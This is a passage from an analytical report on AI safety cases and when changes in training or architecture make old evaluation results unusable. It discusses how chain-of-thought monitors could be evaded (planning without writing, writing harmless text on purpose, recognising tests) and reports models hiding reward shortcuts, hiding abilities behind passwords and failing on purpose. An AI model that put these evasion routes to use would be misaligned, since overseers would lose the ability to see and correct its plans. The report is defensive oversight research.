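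The rule on pausing matters most for assumptions about methods, because it applies as soon as a problem might invalidate the case, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. The dissent report also requires someone to look for assumptions that the training team takes for granted. But every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI, so the procedure doesn't remove the commercial pressure that Goemans and colleagues listed as a defeater. OpenAI does say that internal oversight bodies may read the cases and that auditors will get enough access to check them.

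OpenAI published these guidelines during another pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The company can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. When a company can stop a model this quickly, deciding to stop it is likely to be the slowest part of the response.

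### The objection from safety engineers

People who write safety cases for aircraft and power stations have criticised how AI researchers use the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases but left out much of the method. The success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI unless AI researchers adopt the techniques that made them useful there.

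Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that most of the AI literature focuses on testing whether a finished model is safe to release. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because people made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. In their view, a safety case should start before development and continue until the system goes out of service.

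As an example, they say managers might consider the possible harms of a new architecture, such as one that performs better but hides its reasoning, before building it. Six months later, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. A company that writes its safety case just before release can only measure what such a decision has done to monitorability, after it has already paid for the training. If the case had started with the design, someone would have had to justify the architecture before the company trained the model. Developers can use a planned model's opaque serial depth for this, since they can calculate it in advance.

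Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for linking evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument to explain why the evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, who has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

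The criticism is fair to most of the AI literature but less so to Buhl and colleagues, who recommended starting a safety case during design and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion too brief. They also concede that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work for systems as unpredictable as AI. Their worked example, which covers deceptive models and help with weapons, is a basic outline. It shows how to organise evidence from every stage of development, but some of that evidence doesn't exist yet.

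Developers could adopt two practices immediately. They could keep a hazard log, which records each danger and who is dealing with it, and name a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the risk that remains. They could also log each assumption about methods, record who is dealing with it, and name someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### One assumption written out in full

Many safety plans assume that a model's text shows its consequential reasoning, meaning the reasoning it would need to cause a harm the safety case covers. The text can leave out how the model adds two numbers, but it has to include any plan to disable the monitor that reads it.

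Suppose a company uses a model as a coding agent for its own staff. The numbers and job titles in this entry are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | When the model plans a seriously harmful action, it writes the plan in its chain of thought, in words that a monitor can understand |
| Claim it supports | The company's monitors catch sabotage before it does serious harm |
| Scope | This version of the model, as an internal coding agent, at medium or high reasoning effort. The network runs each layer once per token, and training did not grade the reasoning |
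| Evidence | The hardest problems it can solve without writing would take a strong student about four minutes. The monitor scores 0.8 on realistic coding tests |
| Defeaters | The model may plan without writing, write something harmless on purpose, use words in unusual ways or recognise the tests |
| Triggers | The design adds loops or passes unreadable states between tokens; the four minutes rise above ten; the monitor's score falls below 0.7; someone finds that training graded the reasoning; the model takes a harmful action that its reasoning didn't mention |
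| Owner | The head of monitoring, who doesn't report to the head of training |
| Expiry date | Six months after approval, or when the company changes the model, whichever comes first |
| Fallback | The agent loses network access and can't change security or monitoring code. A person approves any other risky action |

The scope mentions the design and the grading because a change in either could make the reasoning less informative. In the evidence, the four-minute figure shows how much the model needs to write, and the monitor's score shows whether it writes enough in practice.

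The company should base its ten-minute limit on the harm it wants to prevent. If its security staff think the simplest serious sabotage would take a skilled person at least 20 minutes to plan, a ten-minute limit leaves at least a twofold margin. The comparison is rough, because the test uses mathematics problems and a model may be better or worse at planning sabotage than at solving them. The security staff should record this uncertainty as another defeater.

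Results for real models show why the entry needs several triggers. On AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed under the ten-minute limit, and Astra would have exceeded it by a factor of three. But by OpenAI's account Astra was at most twice as deep as GPT-4, so a company that watched only for a threefold increase in depth might have noticed nothing. A limit that separates two models is easy to choose once the results are known, which is another reason to start from the harm when setting one.

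The gap between the monitor's score of 0.8 and the limit of 0.7 guards against false alarms. If the company uses OpenAI's g-mean² score and tests 200 harmful and 200 innocent cases, chance alone typically moves a score of 0.8 by about 0.03, so a fall to 0.7 is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 of each, the score would typically move by about 0.09, and chance would often set off the trigger.

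The expiry date forces a review even after a change that nobody thought to list as a trigger. Six months matches the interval in the EU code, but the company could choose a shorter one if methods were changing quickly.

The owner needs the authority to start the fallback without asking permission. Otherwise, people who want to keep using the agent can delay it by debating whether the trigger has fired. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines automate one such decision: a training run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

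### When the trigger fires

Suppose the company updates the model and finds that it can now solve 15-minute problems without writing. The evidence for the assumption no longer applies, so the assumption is void. Because the developer carries the burden of proof in a safety case, any claim that depended on the assumption is unsupported until someone provides new support.

What happens to the top-level claim depends on what else supports it. Suppose the company's objective is to miss no more than 5% of serious sabotage attempts. The monitor that reads the reasoning misses 10%, and a separate monitor that sees only actions misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

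0.10 × 0.30 = 3%

of attempts, which meets the objective. Once the trigger fires, the company can't count on the first monitor at all. The second one alone misses 30%, six times the limit, so the claim that the agent is safe enough for this use no longer stands.

If the attempts that fool one monitor tend to fool the other, both could miss as many as 10% of attempts, rather than the original 3%. The company should therefore have tested the two monitors together before relying on the calculation.

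The owner then has to act in a fixed order:

1. Record the event and mark the assumption as void.
2. Follow the links from the assumption to every claim that relies on it, including claims in the safety cases of other models.
3. Withdraw any permission that depended on a claim which has lost its support, and start the fallback.
4. Ask the training and monitoring teams either for new evidence or for an argument that doesn't need the assumption.

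Under the fallback, the company has to show that an agent without network access or control of security code can do little serious harm and that people will stop most of what remains, rather than that monitors will catch sabotage by an agent with wide access. If reviewers caught 90% of the attempts that got past the action monitor, the company would again miss 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of attempts. But people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them carefully, so the company has to measure how many they catch too. If it can't show that the restricted agent is safe enough, it has to stop using the agent.

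One of the triggers is more serious because it refutes the assumption for that model, even if the model's design and training haven't changed. This happens when the model takes a harmful action that its reasoning never mentioned. More tests of the same kind wouldn't be enough to restore the assumption, because the earlier tests failed to predict the action. The company would have to find out why the plan didn't appear in the reasoning, and check whether other models trained in the same way have the same fault.

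When the company has new evidence, it should write a new entry and keep the old one on file. The new entry might cover fewer harms, such as only those that would take a person at least an hour to plan. The company can then restore the top-level claim, but only for uses in which shorter plans couldn't do serious damage. The claim still wouldn't cover an agent that can delete a company's backups with one command, however well the model explains its longer plans.

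## When does a change in methods make old evaluation results unusable?

A company whose trigger has fired needs new evidence, but no company can repeat every test after every update, so it has to decide which old results it can still use. A result can go out of date because the model became more capable after the test, or because the test no longer measures what it was designed to measure.

### New abilities and broken tests

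Longer thinking is the simplest way for a model to gain ability without retraining. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles when it used more computation, so a tester on a small budget would have underestimated what a wealthy user could get from the same model. Tools can have a similar effect. A model that fails a hacking exercise in a chat window may pass it once someone gives it a command line and lets it correct its errors. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that reasoning could improve models without a major new training run.

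A change in training can also make a test misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A test that relied on the reasoning would therefore have overstated the improvement.

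A test can also lose its value when people start using models differently. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. Persistence gives such a model more chances to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests.

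If the model has gained ability, testers can update the result by rerunning the old test with the new tools or the larger budget. Rerunning doesn't help if the test no longer measures its target, because the new score would be misleading too.

Testers can check whether a test works by trying it on a case where they already know the answer. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues created such cases by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back, which is some reassurance that testers can use such training to find hidden abilities. But the researchers showed this for the models of 2024, so testers should repeat the check with a model built by the new method.

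### What improvements after training are worth

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) tries to put all such gains on one scale. It covers tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that surrounds a model and directs its work), choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. For each technique, it estimates the "compute-equivalent gain", how much more training compute a developer would have needed for the same improvement. If teaching a model to use a web browser helps as much as training it with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

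Most of the surveyed techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. The survey relied on published results and included no new experiments. The gains can't simply be multiplied together, because a technique that helps greatly on one task may do nothing for another. The figures also predate reasoning models and are now mainly of historical interest.

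In 2024, METR found that further training by OpenAI had raised GPT-4's success rate on METR's agent tasks by about 26 percentage points. METR's own work on prompts and scaffolding added about 8 points, which could be due to chance. Outside testers who can change only prompts and scaffolding may therefore miss much of what a developer could add later.

A later example is DeepSeek's R1, whose cheap reasoning training improved it by roughly as much as a year of earlier progress. In a typical year, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold and algorithms became perhaps six times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 24-fold increase in compute. This conversion is very rough, and a threefold gain in efficiency would make it 12-fold. Even that is more than the gain from most of the techniques in the 2023 survey.

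### Why a safety margin may not cover the next method

Developers leave a safety margin so that a model can't become dangerous between one test and the next. They decide what level of ability would be dangerous, estimate how fast ability is growing, and set a warning threshold far enough below the dangerous level.

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could do tasks that take an expert eight hours, and it can now do two-hour tasks. The length of the tasks it can do would have to double twice. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, that would take about 13 months, but at the 89 days METR measured for models since 2024, it would take less than six. A company that chose yearly tests based on the first figure could have a dangerous model for six months before it found out.

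Ability can also jump from one model to the next. On AISI's test of problem solving without written reasoning, Astra's result was more than three doublings above its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a wide margin or a test of Astra itself would have helped there, not more frequent testing.

Early safety frameworks expressed the margin in effective compute, the measure Cotra used in Bio Anchors. According to the forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, called for a buffer of at least sixfold, with new tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model). At the combined growth rate of 24 times a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about seven months. But a single improvement that multiplies effective compute by five uses up nearly all of the buffer, and one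 that multiplies it by 20 exceeds the buffer more than threefold.

Effective compute is also hard to use as a trigger for new tests. A developer can count operations in advance, but by that count R1 was only 5% beyond V3. To learn that R1's training was far more efficient, the developer has to measure what the model can do, which means already running the tests that the trigger was supposed to prompt.

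Anthropic once had a sixfold buffer too, but dropped the number in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that specific testing methods "may become outdated when new research developments are introduced", and that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Testers would instead match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further research might change the results. The May 2025 version of the policy let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Unlike a number, that wording can't go out of date, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether Anthropic has kept to it.

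Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also gives no fixed figure. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each dangerous level, to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google can test more often or move a threshold if progress speeds up. It can also move a threshold after a model has crossed it, provided the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company override its own warning.

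OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because testers couldn't rule it out. In April 2025 OpenAI found that o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, were below its "High" threshold in every category it tracked. Three months later it launched ChatGPT agent, which could use a browser and a computer, and treated the agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. This approach handles a new method better than a fixed margin does, because OpenAI can treat a model as over the threshold when testers don't know whether it is, but testers still have to realise that they don't know.

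### The retest rules now in force

The main developers have different rules about what prompts a new assessment. Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's policy dates from April, and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in late September that it was still the newest edition. OpenAI is rewriting its main safety framework, so the comparison uses the framework it wrote for European and Californian law.

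| Rule | Elapsed time | Growth in compute | Rise in capability | Change of training | Change of architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months | No | Extra analysis of a "significantly more capable" model | Not named | Not named |
| OpenAI | Decision every six months on whether to update a model's report | No | Update if a material change undermines the case for accepting the risk | Further training is an example of such a change | Not named |
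| Google | Yearly review of the framework, not of each model | Model size is one factor | Full assessment if a gain could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Check after later training runs | Not named |
| EU code | Updated report every six months for the most capable models | Can prompt lighter tests | Update if a material change undermines the case | Further training, new tools or more computation during use | Named only in an exemption |

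The six-month rules have exceptions. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The first exception is risky when somebody outside the company finds a way to do more with an unchanged model. OpenAI could reasonably count that as a change in capability, though this isn't stated in its framework.

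All of these rules would probably have led to new tests of o1, because it was a new model with much better scores. R1 is a harder case, because Google counts two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, which would make R1 a version of V3. Google's check after later training should still have picked up the gain, because it includes general benchmarks. The 2024 rule might not have led to a new test, because R1 followed V3 within about a month and took little extra compute, and the rule's triggers were a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning.

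None of the companies' rules deals well with models that someone else improves after release. In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on R1's reasoning. This gave new abilities to models that Meta and Alibaba had already tested and released, but neither company had done anything that would require it to test again. Davidson and colleagues had warned that such improvements would be hard to govern because so many people can make them.

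For looped transformers, the rules prompt new tests only if the design also makes the model more capable, as it did with Astra. Early signs of strong hacking ability led OpenAI to run more tests, and *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. But if a developer adds loops to make a model cheaper and its scores stay the same, its reasoning might become less informative without prompting a new test.

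Google would assess that model in full before its first outside release if it came from a new foundational training run. For a new version of an existing model, Google first asks whether it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. An ability to plan without writing could count as a new capability, but general benchmarks wouldn't reveal it. OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering this case. It lists the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring as one sign that a model has reached the second of three risk levels for loss of control, but someone still has to measure that ability.

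Of the four, only the EU code mentions architecture in this context. It lets a developer do less work on a model that is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, but only if there is no known difference, in architecture or certain other respects, that could foreseeably increase the risk. A reviewer would have grounds to refuse this exemption for a looped design. A simpler, more direct rule would be for developers to retest whenever a design raises opaque serial depth by more than a set amount.

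### How much should old trials count?

Suppose a model has failed at a dangerous task in 300 independent trials. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

When a system fails every trial, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. A system with a higher success rate would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound holds only for that system on tasks like the ones tested, and 30 attempts at each of ten tasks would provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of 300 tasks.

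Then the developer changes the training. The old trials probably still tell testers something, but less than before. Statisticians who design clinical trials have a similar problem when they want to use data from an earlier trial. In 2000 Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed a method called the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior(p) ∝ likelihood(new data) × likelihood(old data)^a × initial prior(p).

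With 300 failures, the old likelihood is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If a is 0.1, it becomes (1 − p)³⁰, so the old trials count as 30 failures. Applying the same calculation of the upper bound to different weights gives these results:

| Weight on old trials | They count as | Upper bound | New failures needed to return to about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 trials | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 150 trials | 2.0% | 150 |
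| 0.1 | 30 trials | 9.5% | 270 |
| 0 | None | No bound | 300 |

If the old results are given a weight of one tenth, they save only 30 of the 300 trials that a fresh start would take. When a computer can run and mark the trials, testers should run them again rather than argue about the weight. Discounting matters more for slow and expensive tests, such as studies that measure how much a model helps untrained people in a laboratory.

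Past changes of method show how low the weight may need to be. GPT-4 solved at best 4.3% of 600 disguised Blocksworld problems. With a weight of 0.1, those results count as 60 trials with between two and three successes, and the upper bound for the next kind of model is about 11%. The early version of o1 solved 52.8%. For the upper bound to reach that score, the weight would have had to be below 1%, which amounts to discarding the old results. One case isn't enough to set a general rule, and this one is famous because the change was so large. But a developer could repeat the comparison for every test it has run on several generations of models, and use the typical error to choose a weight for each kind of change.

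The power prior also has a less obvious fault. A weight of 0.9 is not the same as 90% confidence that the old results still apply. Suppose testers start with a flat prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, and want the chance that the true rate is above 5%. With a weight of 0.9, the old trials count as 270 failures and the chance is about one in a million. Now suppose instead that the testers are 90% sure the change made no difference, and know nothing about the new rate if it did. The chance is then

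0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%,

because a flat prior puts 95% of its probability above a rate of 5%. Statisticians call the second approach a robust mixture prior. It suits changes of method better, because a new method may leave an ability untouched or transform it, while the power prior assumes that old evidence fades evenly.

The mixture also strongly supports running small retests. If the new model fails all 20 fresh trials, the chance that its success rate is above 5% falls from 9.5% to about 0.2%, because 20 straight failures would be unlikely if the change had produced a large new ability. Twenty trials are much less reassuring if the change might have raised the rate only to 6% or 7%, or if the new model could be failing on purpose.

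Whichever approach testers use, they should choose the weight for old results before they see new ones and explain why the old results should still apply. They should also report the bound with a weight of zero, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on old evidence. If a change removes the feature that made a test work, zero is the only defensible weight. For example, if a monitor caught bad plans in thousands of trials by reading them, those trials should get no weight when the new model doesn't write its plans down.

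Companies already use old results informally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It separately considers whether the newer models' training could have produced such misalignment, which is the right question to ask before relying on the earlier models. It also lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It would help readers if the report also stated how much that possibility reduced Anthropic's confidence.

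### A nuclear rule for deciding what needs approval

Nuclear plants also change after regulators have approved them. Operators replace pumps, update software and rewrite procedures, and regulators can't review every change. In the United States, a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes need new approval. Under the version the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1999, an operator needs approval if a change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria.

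Four of the questions are about whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or harm of accidents and equipment failures that the plant's safety analysis already covers. Two are about whether the change could cause a new type of accident, or a failure with a different result. Another is about whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last is about whether the operator is departing from the evaluation method used in the safety analysis.

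An AI developer could ask similar questions about a planned change.

| Nuclear question | Counterpart for an AI model | Reasoning training | Looped layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known accidents more likely or worse? | Could the model do better at dangerous tasks that testers have already covered? | Yes | Possibly |
| New type of accident? | Could it cause harm in a way no test covers? | Possibly | Yes, by planning without writing |
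| Design limit exceeded? | Could it use up the safety margin? | Yes | Possibly |
| Departure from the evaluation method? | Does the change affect something a test relies on? | Yes, since old limits on thinking time no longer apply | Yes, if a test reads the reasoning |

The question about evaluation methods is the most useful one to borrow, because the companies' retest rules have nothing quite like it. It would have required a review of looping even if nobody expected the model to become more capable. It also makes developers keep a list of what each test relies on. A single yes requires a review, so an engineer doesn't have to prove the change is dangerous.

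The comparison fails in several ways. A nuclear operator compares a change with a detailed safety analysis that a regulator has accepted, and most AI developers have no equivalent document. Engineers can trace how a pump affects the parts of the plant connected to it, whereas further training can alter any of a network's weights and therefore any of its behaviour. OpenAI gives a related reason to doubt that AI safety cases can be as rigorous as nuclear ones, which is the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. Nobody can yet say what would count as a "minimal" increase in the chance of an AI disaster, because the original chance is itself a guess.

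Nuclear operators answer the questions themselves, as AI companies would. But the operators have to keep written records and report their changes to the regulator, which can inspect the records and penalise a wrong answer. Without a similar check, an AI developer in a hurry could answer no to every question.

### False alarms and missed changes

Frequent retesting has drawbacks. Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months of improvements to six, because the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and left less time to improve their methods. Monitoring models is expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

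Missing a change can cost much more than retesting. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a full retest costs $500,000 and releasing a model with an undetected dangerous ability would cause $500 million of damage on average. If the test would find the ability and the company would act on the result, retesting is worthwhile whenever the chance of such an ability is above 0.1%. The case for retesting is stronger for a model with published weights, because the developer can't recall it.

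Developers can reduce the cost by running a cheap test first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes this approach. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI planned to combine inexpensive "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". Suppose a company makes 50 updates a year, two of which create a dangerous ability, and can make its cheap test strict or lenient.

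| Setting of the cheap test | Dangerous updates flagged | Harmless updates flagged | Full retests a year | Dangerous updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 20% | about 11 | one every 5 years |
| Strict | 99% | 50% | about 26 | one every 50 years |

The strict setting costs about $7.3 million a year more in full retests and prevents about $90 million a year in expected damage. At these costs, it is acceptable that 24 out of 26 alarms are false, as long as the false alarms don't lead staff to start dismissing all of them.

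The calculation assumes that the company knows how often its cheap test works. It can only have learned that from past updates, so the 90% and 99% figures depend on models continuing to change in familiar ways. A benchmark that reliably detected gains from more training data might detect nothing when a new design makes the reasoning unreadable. A developer that knows it has changed the architecture or introduced a new kind of training should therefore skip the cheap test and run the full one.
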